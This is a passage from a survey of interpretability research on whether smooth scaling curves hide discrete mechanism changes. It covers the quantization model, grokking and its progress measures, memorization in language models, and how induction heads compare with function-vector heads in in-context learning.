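$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(a+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(a+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

"Remaining" here means above the floor that would be left even with every quantum learned, since no one can predict text perfectly.

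If $a = 0.5$, the most common quantum is needed for 38 percent of predictions. A network that has learned the first 100 quanta is missing the one it needs for 7.6 percent of predictions, and a network that has learned the first 400 is missing it for 3.8 percent. Learning four times as many quanta halves the remaining loss, because $4^{-0.5} = 1/2$. Each quantum is learned in a single step, but the hundredth is needed for only 0.04 percent of predictions, and learning it removes about half a percent of the remaining loss, which is too little to notice in the average.

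To relate skills to model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. With $a = 0.5$, a network four times as large therefore has half the remaining loss. If a network must see a fixed number of examples of each skill, learning four times as many skills takes eight times the data, because the rarer skills appear less often in text. Real exponents are far smaller than 0.5. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 across six Pythia models, which means that quadrupling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 11 percent.

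Two terms from genetics describe how the loss on a single prediction falls as models grow. A prediction is *monogenic* if it depends on one quantum, so its loss falls in one step at some model size. It is *polygenic* if several quanta each improve it, so its loss falls in several steps, which look like a slope if there are enough of them.

In this theory, a large network has every skill a smaller one has, plus some rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues assume that networks of every size use similar computations for shared skills. If that is right, the steps beneath a smooth curve are new abilities, and small models can still show how larger ones perform the skills they have in common. The researchers acknowledge that scaling might instead change what networks learn altogether. The theory gives no reason to expect one mechanism to replace another as networks grow, but it does show that a smooth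 loss curve is not evidence against such replacement.

### Tasks built from known parts

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on a task made of 500 subtasks. In each, the network is given a string of 100 bits and must determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions is odd or even. The positions differ between subtasks, and the network has to learn them. Some subtasks come up much more often than others, following a power law with $a = 0.4$.

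Average loss fell along a power law as network width increased from 10 neurons to 500. For each task, networks below a rough threshold size failed and larger ones succeeded. The results were noisier across network sizes than across amounts of data, possibly because the random starting weights influenced which tasks a network learned.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained one network on 64 such tasks, with two hidden positions each. The loss on each task dropped suddenly at its own time, but the transition in the average loss took 22.6 times as long as the transition for the median task. The network generally learned more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Two more runs from new random weights gave −0.77 and −0.71, so frequency explains much of the order but not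 all of it.

They also built a polygenic case, in which each task combined two hidden parities and the answer was 0 only if both were 1. If a network has learned only one parity, then half the time that parity is 0 and the answer must be 1. Otherwise the network can only guess, so its average loss should plateau at half a bit. In the example they highlight, the network learned the first parity by step 750, the loss stayed near half a bit for roughly the next 10,000 steps, and then it fell again as the network learned the second.

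Another of their experiments is closer to the question of mechanism. Each harder task had an easier one as a component, so a network could learn the easy task first and build on it, or learn the hard one directly. When the two kinds came up almost equally often, the networks never learned a hard task before its component. When hard tasks came up five times as often, the networks learned the hard task first in 73 of 96 cases, and the loss curves looked more like those of a network taking shortcuts. The functions to be learned were the same in both conditions, so if the interpretation is right, changing the mix of data was enough to change how the networks reached the same answers.

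Researchers designed all of these tasks to consist of separate pieces. The tasks show that a smooth curve can consist entirely of steps, but they leave open the harder question of whether ordinary text also consists of separate pieces.

### Steps beneath a language model's loss

Chen and colleagues found an early example in BERT, whose loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. That drop contained two sudden changes, one inside the network and a later one in its behavior. First, some attention heads began to concentrate on words grammatically connected to the one being processed, such as a verb's object. Then the network became much better at preferring a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

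To test whether the specialized attention heads caused the jump in grammar, Chen and colleagues trained further networks with a penalty on attention between grammatically connected words. The specialized heads did not form and the jump did not occur. After 100,000 steps, these networks chose the grammatical sentence 67 percent of the time, against 74 percent for ordinary ones. They still improved in another way, which seems to have relied more on distant words. The probability they gave to a missing word rose in separate jumps, first with long stretches of text around it and later with shorter ones, while the average loss fell gradually. However, across 25 published BERT runs, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how much of this attention structure a network had and how good its grammar was, which limits what the experiment shows.

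It helps to know in advance which skill to look for. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to find jumps without that knowledge by splitting the loss in two ways. They followed each example separately, and they also divided every training step into movements along different directions in the space of parameters. For a direction $b$, the change in the loss on example $x$ is roughly

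$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\ \langle b, \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\rangle,$$

the slope of the loss along $b$ times the distance the parameters $\theta$ moved along $b$. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Summing these changes over training gives each example one loss curve per direction, and the researchers then grouped examples whose curves had similar shapes.

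One test of this method used a 9-million-parameter transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits (hundreds, tens and so on) but did not pick out carrying. Only 51 percent of the examples in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97 percent when the loss was split by direction. On English text, a 40-million-parameter model yielded groups such as the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause.

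Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 36 percent of their groups had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss flattened out, compared with none when they grouped by ordinary loss. This is weaker evidence of sudden change than it seems, though. They identify a breakthrough with essentially the formula that Chen and colleagues used, and count it as hidden if it comes late enough. The count therefore depends on when each curve bends most, and the bend need not be sharp. The method also needs closely spaced checkpoints, 20 steps apart in the addition experiment, which would take a lot of resources for a large model.

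The largest test so far is by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained more than 100 language models, with up to 6 billion parameters, and recorded the loss on individual tokens. Typically a token's loss stayed high, fell within a short interval and then stayed low. The drops had similar shapes and differed mainly in timing. Wang and colleagues used the timing alone to closely reconstruct how fast the average loss fell over training and across amounts of data and model sizes. For the comparison across sizes, they trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each.

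When training gave more weight to text that a model was about to learn, the model's loss on held-out text fell 11 percent faster.

This is strong evidence that steps contribute to the smooth curve in real language models. It is weaker evidence that each token has only one step, because Wang and colleagues fitted every token with a single S-shaped curve, which can be steep or shallow but cannot represent several separate steps. They say they chose it as a simple way to extract the main drop from noisy data.

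Michaud and colleagues had looked at the same question in the Pythia models, using about 10 million tokens, and got a different impression. On some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but more typically it fell at several. The different size ranges could explain part of the disagreement. The Pythia models ran from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, a factor of more than 300, while those of Wang and colleagues spanned a factor of about 15. If the loss on a token drops three or four times across the wider range, it might well drop only once in the narrower one.

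### From a step in the loss to a new mechanism

Polygenic predictions, which depend on many quanta, make the quantization model hard to test. Under the model, the loss on a token falls in one step if it depends on one quantum and smoothly if it depends on many. Since either pattern fits, loss curves alone can hardly count against the model. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete units, and that treating scaling as a smooth process might be simpler.

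Identifying the quanta independently would solve this problem. Michaud and colleagues made a first attempt with the smallest Pythia model. For 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well, they computed how each parameter would have to change to improve the prediction, then grouped the tokens for which these changes were similar. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, but Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which is too large for a demanding test. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that such groups often do not correspond to skills a person can interpret, and that the theory mostly ignores how skills build on each other.

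Networks also need not learn skills in order of frequency, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Physics of Skill Learning* that a network can learn a skill partially, gradually, or with reversals. They also trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. In a simplified mathematical model, the delay grew in proportion to the second task's rarity under plain gradient descent, but hardly depended on rarity under a variant that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient.

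A clean step on one task does not prove that a single new mechanism appeared. Minniti and colleagues warn that the loss would look the same if several partly learned computations were completed together, or combined to solve the task at the same moment. Their staircase experiment has this limit. The half-bit plateau matches a network that has found one parity, but the loss does not show how the network computes it. David Krakauer and colleagues, cited in the survey of emergent abilities, argue more broadly that no performance curve, smooth or abrupt, can settle whether an ability is emergent, since that requires identifying the internal mechanism that explains it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, it is still an open question which jumps in behavior reflect real changes inside the model.

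Luck also matters, because most scaling studies plot only one training run per size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size, starting from different random weights, on sums of numbers with up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The results fell into two clusters, networks that mostly failed and networks that mostly succeeded. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful networks rose gradually. Someone who trained one network per size would probably have seen a jump, at a size that depended on the random weights. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous loss, so they were not caused by scoring answers as simply right or wrong.

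The one real discontinuity was the sudden appearance of highly successful networks at three layers, well below the depth at which most networks succeeded. Because there is no depth between two and three layers, a change in depth cannot be any sharper.

Zhao and colleagues found the clearest link to mechanism in a grammar task where networks turned statements into questions. The training questions fit two rules. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main verb's auxiliary. Both turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" But from "My unicorn that can sing does move", the first rule wrongly produces "Can my unicorn that sing does move?" With three layers, most networks got around 70 percent of such test sentences right and applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 networks got all of them right, and some got none.

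Those six-layer networks had the same size and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. They passed the same training questions but gave opposite answers to new ones, so their mechanisms differ by the criterion of new inputs. A researcher who trained only one network at each size could see the rule switch between two neighboring sizes, in either direction, even if the difference in size didn't cause the switch.

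## Grokking: from memorizing answers to computing them

Researchers have watched one mechanism replace another inside a single small network. The network first memorizes the answers to its training examples, and much later it computes them. Both mechanisms give correct answers on those examples, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from those answers alone.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic results. Their main example was division modulo 97, where *a*/*b* is the number that, when multiplied by *b*, leaves a remainder of *a* after division by 97. The network saw half of the table during training. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all of the training entries right. On the other half, it showed very little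 sign of success until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. They called this late success *grokking*.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In another task, which combined reorderings of five objects, the networks needed 25 to 30 percent of the table to learn the rule in reasonable time. In that range, removing another 1 percent of the table increased the learning time by 40 to 50 percent. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose almost together. On one complicated formula, the networks memorized the entries they had seen but never learned the rule, even with 95 percent of the table.

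### What changes inside

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100 percent after about 10,000 epochs, or full passes through the training data. The trained network used the Clock algorithm on five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

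Any pattern in the network's logits is a sum of waves of different frequencies, as a sound is a sum of pitches. The Clock algorithm uses only the five frequencies of its circles, while a stored table need not favor any frequency. Nanda and colleagues used this difference to define two *progress measures*, quantities that change steadily before a sudden change in behavior and help to explain it. The *restricted loss* is the network's loss after deleting every frequency except those five, so it is low once the algorithm works. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples after deleting only those five. It stays low as long as the network can answer from its stored table, and rises when the right answers start to depend on the algorithm.

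The measures divide the training run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat and low | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

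Changes in the network's accuracy did not match changes in its mechanism. On the training pairs, the network kept giving the right answers while its computation changed from a lookup to an algorithm. The rising excluded loss was a sign of this change, and measuring it requires access to the network's internals. On the unseen pairs, accuracy jumped even though the algorithm had grown gradually over thousands of epochs. The jump came only during cleanup, when the algorithm was already in place and the stored table was fading.

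Both mismatches can have the same cause. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes the network's logits as the sum of contributions from a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit. Suppose that, over training, the memorizing circuit's contribution falls from 10 to 0 while the generalizing circuit's rises from 0 to 10. On a training pair both circuits favor the right answer, so its logit stays at 10 throughout. On an unseen pair the memorizing circuit favors some wrong answer, so the network answers wrongly when the contributions are 6 and 4 and correctly when they are 4 and 6. If this switch happens at about the same time for most unseen pairs, accuracy shoots up although neither circuit has changed abruptly. A pass mark applied to a smoothly changing quantity has the same effect, as in the benchmark scores discussed earlier. In this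 example the loss on unseen pairs would fall steadily, whereas in the real network it stayed flat through circuit formation.

Grokking therefore replaces one mechanism completely with another, but it does so gradually. If a checkpoint were saved every hundred epochs, any two consecutive checkpoints would contain nearly the same mixture of the table of memorized answers and the algorithm. Grokking is not a mechanistic discontinuity in the strict sense, and only someone who compared an early checkpoint with a late one would see a clean switch.

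The progress measures are also limited in practice because researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. Nanda and colleagues had to know the five frequencies before they could track them, and they could not predict when the jump would come. They see the work as a proof of concept, since it took a lot of manual effort and its measures apply to one task.

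### Why the algorithm wins

A network that already gets every training example right would seem to have no reason to change. Varma and colleagues find the reason in *weight decay*, a common addition to the training loss that penalizes large parameters:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The task loss is never quite zero, and the network can always lower it by making its right answers more confident. This takes larger logits and usually larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits from small parameters. If a stored table needs parameters whose squares add up to 400 to produce the same logits that an algorithm produces with 100, training can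 lower the total loss by shifting from the table to the algorithm, even though the answers to the training examples stay the same.

Grokking also requires that the efficient circuit generalize and that training build it more slowly than the memorized table, since otherwise there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues confirmed that these conditions together are enough by simulating two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all examples and the other only on the training examples, and letting training adjust the strength of each. The simulation reproduced the late drop in loss on unseen examples. The drop did not occur when they made the generalizing table less efficient, and the delay disappeared when both tables strengthened at the same speed.

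This account predicts that, to produce the same logits, the algorithm needs parameters of the same size however many examples there are, while a table needs larger parameters with every added entry. Below some critical number of examples, the table must therefore need smaller parameters than the algorithm. Varma and colleagues tested the table and the algorithm separately by training some networks on random answers, which leave no rule to find, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on the algorithm. For the same logits, the first group needed larger parameters as the number of examples grew, but the second group did not.

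They then predicted that a network that has already found the algorithm should go back to memorizing answers if it is trained further on fewer examples than the critical number. Nobody had reported this effect before. To test it, they took networks that had learned all the sums modulo 113 and continued training them on a small part of that set. Below the critical number, accuracy on the remaining sums fell sharply to nearly zero, and the critical number was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried. They call this *ungrokking*. The network had already seen every example in the smaller set, so nothing in the new data contradicted the algorithm.

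Near the threshold, the two mechanisms can also coexist in a finished network. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six clearly ended up partway between memorizing and computing. One of the six had 83 percent accuracy on unseen sums.

The account's weak point is that it depends on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularization, meaning a constraint that favors simpler solutions. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step example. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and speculate that ordinary gradient descent also tends toward efficient circuits, but more weakly. This would explain why grokking still happens without weight decay but takes longer.

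Arithmetic does not always produce a delay either. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the size of a network's weights. They induced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, removed it by changing the architecture. When he forced every vector in the residual stream to have the same length, networks that learned modular addition or multiplication improved on seen and unseen pairs together, with no separate memorizing phase. Fixing the attention weights so that every position counted equally had the same effect. On the task of combining reorderings, networks with the length constraint learned the training examples perfectly but never generalized. Because of a small design choice, two networks that learn the same task can therefore differ in whether they memorize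 the training examples before reaching an algorithm.

### Size and the order of learning

These experiments follow one network through training. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, varied the network's size. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo different primes, using half of each division table for training, and repeated each combination of width and prime from ten random initializations.

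They reasoned that a network has to be able to store the training answers before it can memorize them, so they estimated how many bits a network can hold. If the answers were random, each would be one of $p+2$ symbols (the $p$ numbers, a division sign and an equals sign) and would take $\log_2(p+2)$ bits to store. For $p = 113$ with half the pairs in training, the whole set takes

$$0.5 \times 113 \times 112 \times \log_2 115 \approx 43{,}300 \text{ bits.}$$

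Song and Ye measured capacity by training networks on larger and larger sets of random answers until the amount stored stopped growing. Capacity rose by about 0.785 bits for every added parameter. Storing 43,300 bits therefore takes about 55,000 parameters, or a width of about 38 in their design.

Many networks above this size did not memorize first. As size increased, Song and Ye found three regimes. The smallest networks *underfit*, remaining inaccurate on both seen and unseen pairs. Somewhat larger ones *generalized immediately*: their accuracy on unseen pairs rose along with their accuracy on seen ones. Only larger networks *memorized first* and generalized later. The smallest networks to master the task were often slightly smaller than the capacity estimate, so they must have learned something more compact than the table.

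Song and Ye explain the order by comparing two times. *Memorization time* is the number of epochs a network needs to get 99 percent of a training set right with random answers that take as many bits as the real ones. *Generalization time* is the number of epochs it needs to get 99 percent of the unseen pairs right on the real task. Both fall as networks grow, but memorization time falls faster at first. For $p = 113$, networks with about 146,000 parameters took 814 epochs on average to memorize random answers, and networks with about 1.5 million took 17, nearly 50 times fewer. Their fitted formula for generalization time gives only about a 13-fold reduction over a similar tenfold increase in size. Below the size at which the two times are equal, a network learns the rule before it has had time to memorize the training answers, even if it has enough capacity to store them.

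Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the network size at which the two times crossed predicted the order of the thresholds almost perfectly. The thresholds themselves were consistently lower, with networks beginning to memorize first at sizes about 32 percent below the crossing. This gap varied with the training settings, so predicting a threshold would require recalibrating for each group of settings. Tests with deeper networks and with other initial weights were inconclusive, because in most cases Song and Ye could not locate both the crossing and the threshold.

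As $p$ grows and the table gets larger, the number of bits to memorize grows faster than $p^2$, which slows memorization, while the number of epochs needed to generalize falls slightly. When they extended their formulas beyond the primes they had fitted, the memorization and generalization curves stopped crossing at a critical value of $p$ of about 168, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 193. They predict that above this value, no network of any size should consistently memorize first.

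The tests at larger primes support the trend better than they support the predicted limit. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size that Song and Ye tried showed a delay in all ten runs, but at 173, 181 and 191, which are also above the limit, five sizes did. A size counts as consistently delayed only if every run shows a delay, so one run without a delay is enough to fail the test. At 197, one size generalized late in eight of ten runs, though only by an epoch or two. When Song and Ye measured the two times directly at 197, the curves crossed, contrary to the formulas. When they cut the training share to 40 percent or less, the delay returned in all five runs.

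Song and Ye classified the regimes from accuracy curves and did not compare the internal computations of small and large networks, so it is unclear how much their results bear on mechanism. Networks in both upper regimes become nearly perfect on unseen pairs, so most of them probably end up using some algorithm. Size changes the order of learning, which could still produce different mechanisms in two finished models if training stopped after the larger one had memorized the training answers and before it had found the rule. Near the threshold, this window can be very short. At $p = 113$ and about 138,000 parameters, all ten networks memorized first, but the shortest delay was two epochs, far shorter than the thousandfold delay that Power and colleagues found.

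### Memorizing and generalizing in language models

Unlike a network filling in a table, a language model usually sees each training text about once, and there is far more text than it could store. If 0.785 bits per parameter held for language models, the largest model that Wang and colleagues trained, with 6 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, could store about half a bit per token. The figure comes from tiny transformers, but even if it were off by a factor of several, such a model would be closer to the networks that generalize immediately than to those that memorize first. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that larger models need more training data before they move from copying their training sequences to generalizing, which fits the idea that networks with more room to store examples are more likely to store them.

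In grokking, memorization comes first, but most of the evidence from language models shows the opposite order. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models trained on four-digit sums, some with deliberately wrong answers, such as 7143 for 3012 + 2473. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct sum for nearly all of the mislabeled examples, though it never appeared in their training data. They memorized the wrong answers only later, and the mechanisms for computing and memorizing then existed side by side. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) likewise describes a smooth shift from representations based on general patterns toward ones based on memorized text.

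In ordinary pretraining, memorization and generalization seem to develop together. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tracked passages that Pythia models can recite, meaning that a model given the first 32 tokens produces the next 32 exactly. By step 10,000, the model with 1 billion parameters predicted more than 80 percent of the tokens in these passages correctly. At about the same step, its score on a test of basic grammar reached its first plateau. So the model was storing particular passages while it was still learning the general rules of English. The sample was small, with 32 passages in each of four groups, and the results don't cover facts that a model can state in its own words.

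The strongest claim that grokking does occur in pretraining comes from Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter *mixture-of-experts* model, which passes each input through only some of its blocks, called experts. They matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions and found that the model's accuracy on the questions rose some time after its loss on the texts had leveled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model learned later, and they found no moment at which the whole model switched from memorizing to generalizing.

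Li and colleagues describe a looser phenomenon than grokking on arithmetic. They count a text as memorized when its loss is low and stays low, but this can also happen because the text is easy to predict. They grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so a sudden rise in accuracy within each group is partly a product of the grouping. Only the lag between memorizing the texts and answering the questions is informative, and it depends on how well the texts match the questions.

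Their internal evidence is more relevant to mechanisms. After the loss on a group of texts had leveled off, the routes those texts took through the experts kept changing. Similar texts came to share more of their routes, and each text's route became smoother from layer to layer. This resembles the hidden half of grokking, when a network reorganizes internally while its training loss hardly moves. But a route shows only which parts of the model are active, not what they compute, so more sharing could reflect a new algorithm or just a tidier division of labor. The routing measures also correlated with benchmark accuracy at about 0.9 or higher. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each uses at most ten checkpoints and almost any two quantities that change steadily over training will correlate.

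Eichin and colleagues also compared model sizes, and the arithmetic results seem least safe to extrapolate on this point. In Song and Ye's formula, larger networks memorize faster, which agrees with earlier work on language models, but the Pythia results contradict that work. In the smaller Pythia models, weight decay and training on other text steadily eroded passages the model had memorized from many repetitions, much as one would expect from the circuit-efficiency account. The erosion weakened as the models grew, and in the largest ones weight decay on average slightly helped to preserve memorized text. The way models store this text may also change with size. Disabling a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation in models of up to 1 billion parameters, but Eichin and colleagues don't report this result for larger ones. Larger models might spread the job over several heads,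 or the simple search for the head might have missed the right one.

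## Induction heads and in-context learning in small and large models

Language models can recite passages memorized during training, but they can also complete patterns that appear only in the prompt, such as a made-up name that appears twice. Researchers call this use of information in the prompt, with no change to the parameters, *in-context learning*. One proposed mechanism for it, the induction head, is a good test case because the researchers who studied it in tiny models argued that it serves the same function in large ones.

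### How an induction head completes a pattern

Suppose a story introduces someone called Mira Kestrel, and the model has just read "Mira" for the second time. If each name is one token, the model should predict "Kestrel" next, even if the two names never occurred together in its training data. Two attention heads in different layers can make this prediction.

The first is a *previous-token head*, which copies information about the preceding token into each position. The residual stream at "Kestrel" therefore records that "Mira" came before it. The second is the *induction head*, which sits in a later layer. At the second "Mira", it compares the current token with the records at all earlier positions and attends mostly to the match, at "Kestrel". It then copies that token's identity toward the output and raises the logit of "Kestrel".

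Induction heads follow the rule "A was followed by B, so after another A, predict B". The rule works for any two tokens because the heads compare tokens with each other instead of using a stored table. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to implement it, since one head uses the output of another in an earlier layer.

To find induction heads in models too large to take apart, Olsson and colleagues define them by their behavior. They show the model a random sequence of tokens twice and look for heads that attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise its logit. A head can pass this test without using the two-step circuit. In GPT-2, for example, they saw signs of another method, in which the earlier head finds where the current token last occurred and the induction head attends to the next position. *Some common confusion about induction heads*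 objects that researchers often describe the circuit and then assume that it explains the heads that pass the test in big models, although the circuit does not fully describe even a two-layer model.

### The argument for one mechanism at every size

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference started below 0.15 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the correct token is typically about one and a half times as probable at position 500 as at position 50.

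Induction heads formed in the same window of training, and the training loss briefly fell faster. Models with only one layer showed neither change. Models with more layers also began to make the errors expected from induction heads. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After induction heads formed, these models were worse at predicting "Potter" there, because they predicted "Dursley" again.

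Two interventions suggest that the heads cause the improvement. The researchers altered the attention mechanism so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, and one-layer models then improved in the same way. When they ablated induction heads in small models without MLP blocks, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared.

They had no such ablations for their largest models, and only about 15 checkpoints of each. For those models they relied partly on their argument from simplicity, since models of every size with more than one layer went through the same abrupt change and reached about the same score.

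They rated this argument as evidence by analogy only. Larger models have more heads, so other circuits that span several layers could form in the same window and together contribute more than induction heads do. The score could also stay constant while the mechanism changes, because large models already predict the 50th token better than small ones do and may need additional mechanisms to improve by the same 0.4 nats.

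### Heads that carry the task

A model can't complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" by copying, because "Cairo" appears nowhere in the prompt. Eric Todd and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, something like "name the capital". The sum of these heads' average outputs is a *function vector*. If researchers insert a function vector for antonyms into a prompt that contains no antonyms, the model starts producing antonyms.

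Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these *function-vector heads* with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were Pythia models, four were versions of GPT-2 and one was Meta's Llama 2. To score a head, they first recorded its average output on many correct prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might begin "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens", and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. The score is the resulting gain for the right answer:

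$$S(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average output of head $a$ on correct prompts, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's probability for the right answer $y$. If replacing the head's output with $\bar{a}$ raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15.

The scores came from 26 tasks, and the evaluation used 19 others. Of those 19, eleven came from Todd's collection, four were variations on tasks in it, and four required the model to track which property belonged to which thing. Every prompt contained ten worked examples and a question.

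### The test on twelve models

Yin and Steinhardt first ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages. Ablating function-vector heads hurt accuracy the most, and ablating induction heads hurt it more than ablating random heads.

This comparison was flawed because ablating more heads of one kind increasingly meant ablating heads of the other kind too. The top 2 percent of heads on the induction score and the top 2 percent on the function-vector score hardly overlapped, and seven of the models had no overlap at all. But function-vector heads typically also ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

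They therefore repeated the experiment, this time sparing any head in the top 2 percent for function vectors when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy little more than ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced it a lot, and the gap between the two widened as models grew. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

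The comparison is weakest for the smallest model, which has only 48 heads. Two percent of its heads is a single head, compared with about 20 of the 1,024 heads in the largest Pythia model tested. The smallest model's function-vector scores were also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop function-vector heads. In that case, the two kinds of head would matter equally in this model because function-vector heads have barely formed.

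### Two measures with one name

These results seem to contradict those of Olsson and colleagues, but the two teams measured different things. Yin and Steinhardt measured *few-shot accuracy*, the share of questions a model answers correctly after a few examples. Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which Yin and Steinhardt call the *token-loss difference*. Olsson and colleagues explained the distinction and chose the loss-based measure because it does not depend on which tasks are chosen. However, both measures are called "in-context learning", and later researchers often took evidence about one as evidence about the other.

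Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, which is the opposite ranking. This gap shrank as models grew. The account by Olsson and colleagues therefore holds fairly well in larger models on the measure they used, but it does not extend to learning a task from examples.

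Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, show how much copying affects the loss-based measure. In their training data, an induction head could have correctly predicted 31.7 percent of tokens by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. When they computed the token-loss difference only on texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, it no longer jumped suddenly during an ordinary model's training.

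The token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, so it did not indicate that the heads responsible for few-shot learning might differ between them. Researchers had to ablate heads to find the difference, because few-shot accuracy alone would not have revealed it either.

### A shift in shares

The contribution of each kind of head seems to change gradually with model size, since Yin and Steinhardt describe a gap that widens as models grow. But their 12 models are too widely spaced in size to rule out a sudden change in mechanism, and they differ in other ways too. For example, the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters has a third as many heads as the one with 410 million, and each head is four times as large.

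Even so, the mechanisms differ when judged by interventions. Ablating the induction heads has a similar effect to ablating the function-vector heads in the smallest model, but a very different effect in the largest ones. Someone who studied few-shot learning only in the smallest model could reasonably conclude that induction heads are worth monitoring or editing, but those would be the wrong heads to work on in a model a hundred times larger.

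A head's score does not always reflect its importance. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction scores were similar across model sizes and that function-vector scores had no clear trend. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in models with up to 1 billion parameters. Mixing short copying exercises into the training text strengthened the induction heads but did not reliably improve few-shot performance. Ablating the strongest induction heads did the most damage in models trained only on natural text.

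Some heads also change from induction heads to function-vector heads during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end. Yin and Steinhardt found that many of the later function-vector heads began with high induction scores that then declined. They found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. With only eight checkpoints per model, they could not tell how quickly any one head changed.

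They suggest that induction heads may be a simple mechanism that training later develops into a better one. Another possibility is that these heads combine induction with another mechanism, and that their induction scores fall as they take on more functions. But ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still seriously impaired in-context learning, which is hard to explain if the heads matter because they combine the two mechanisms.

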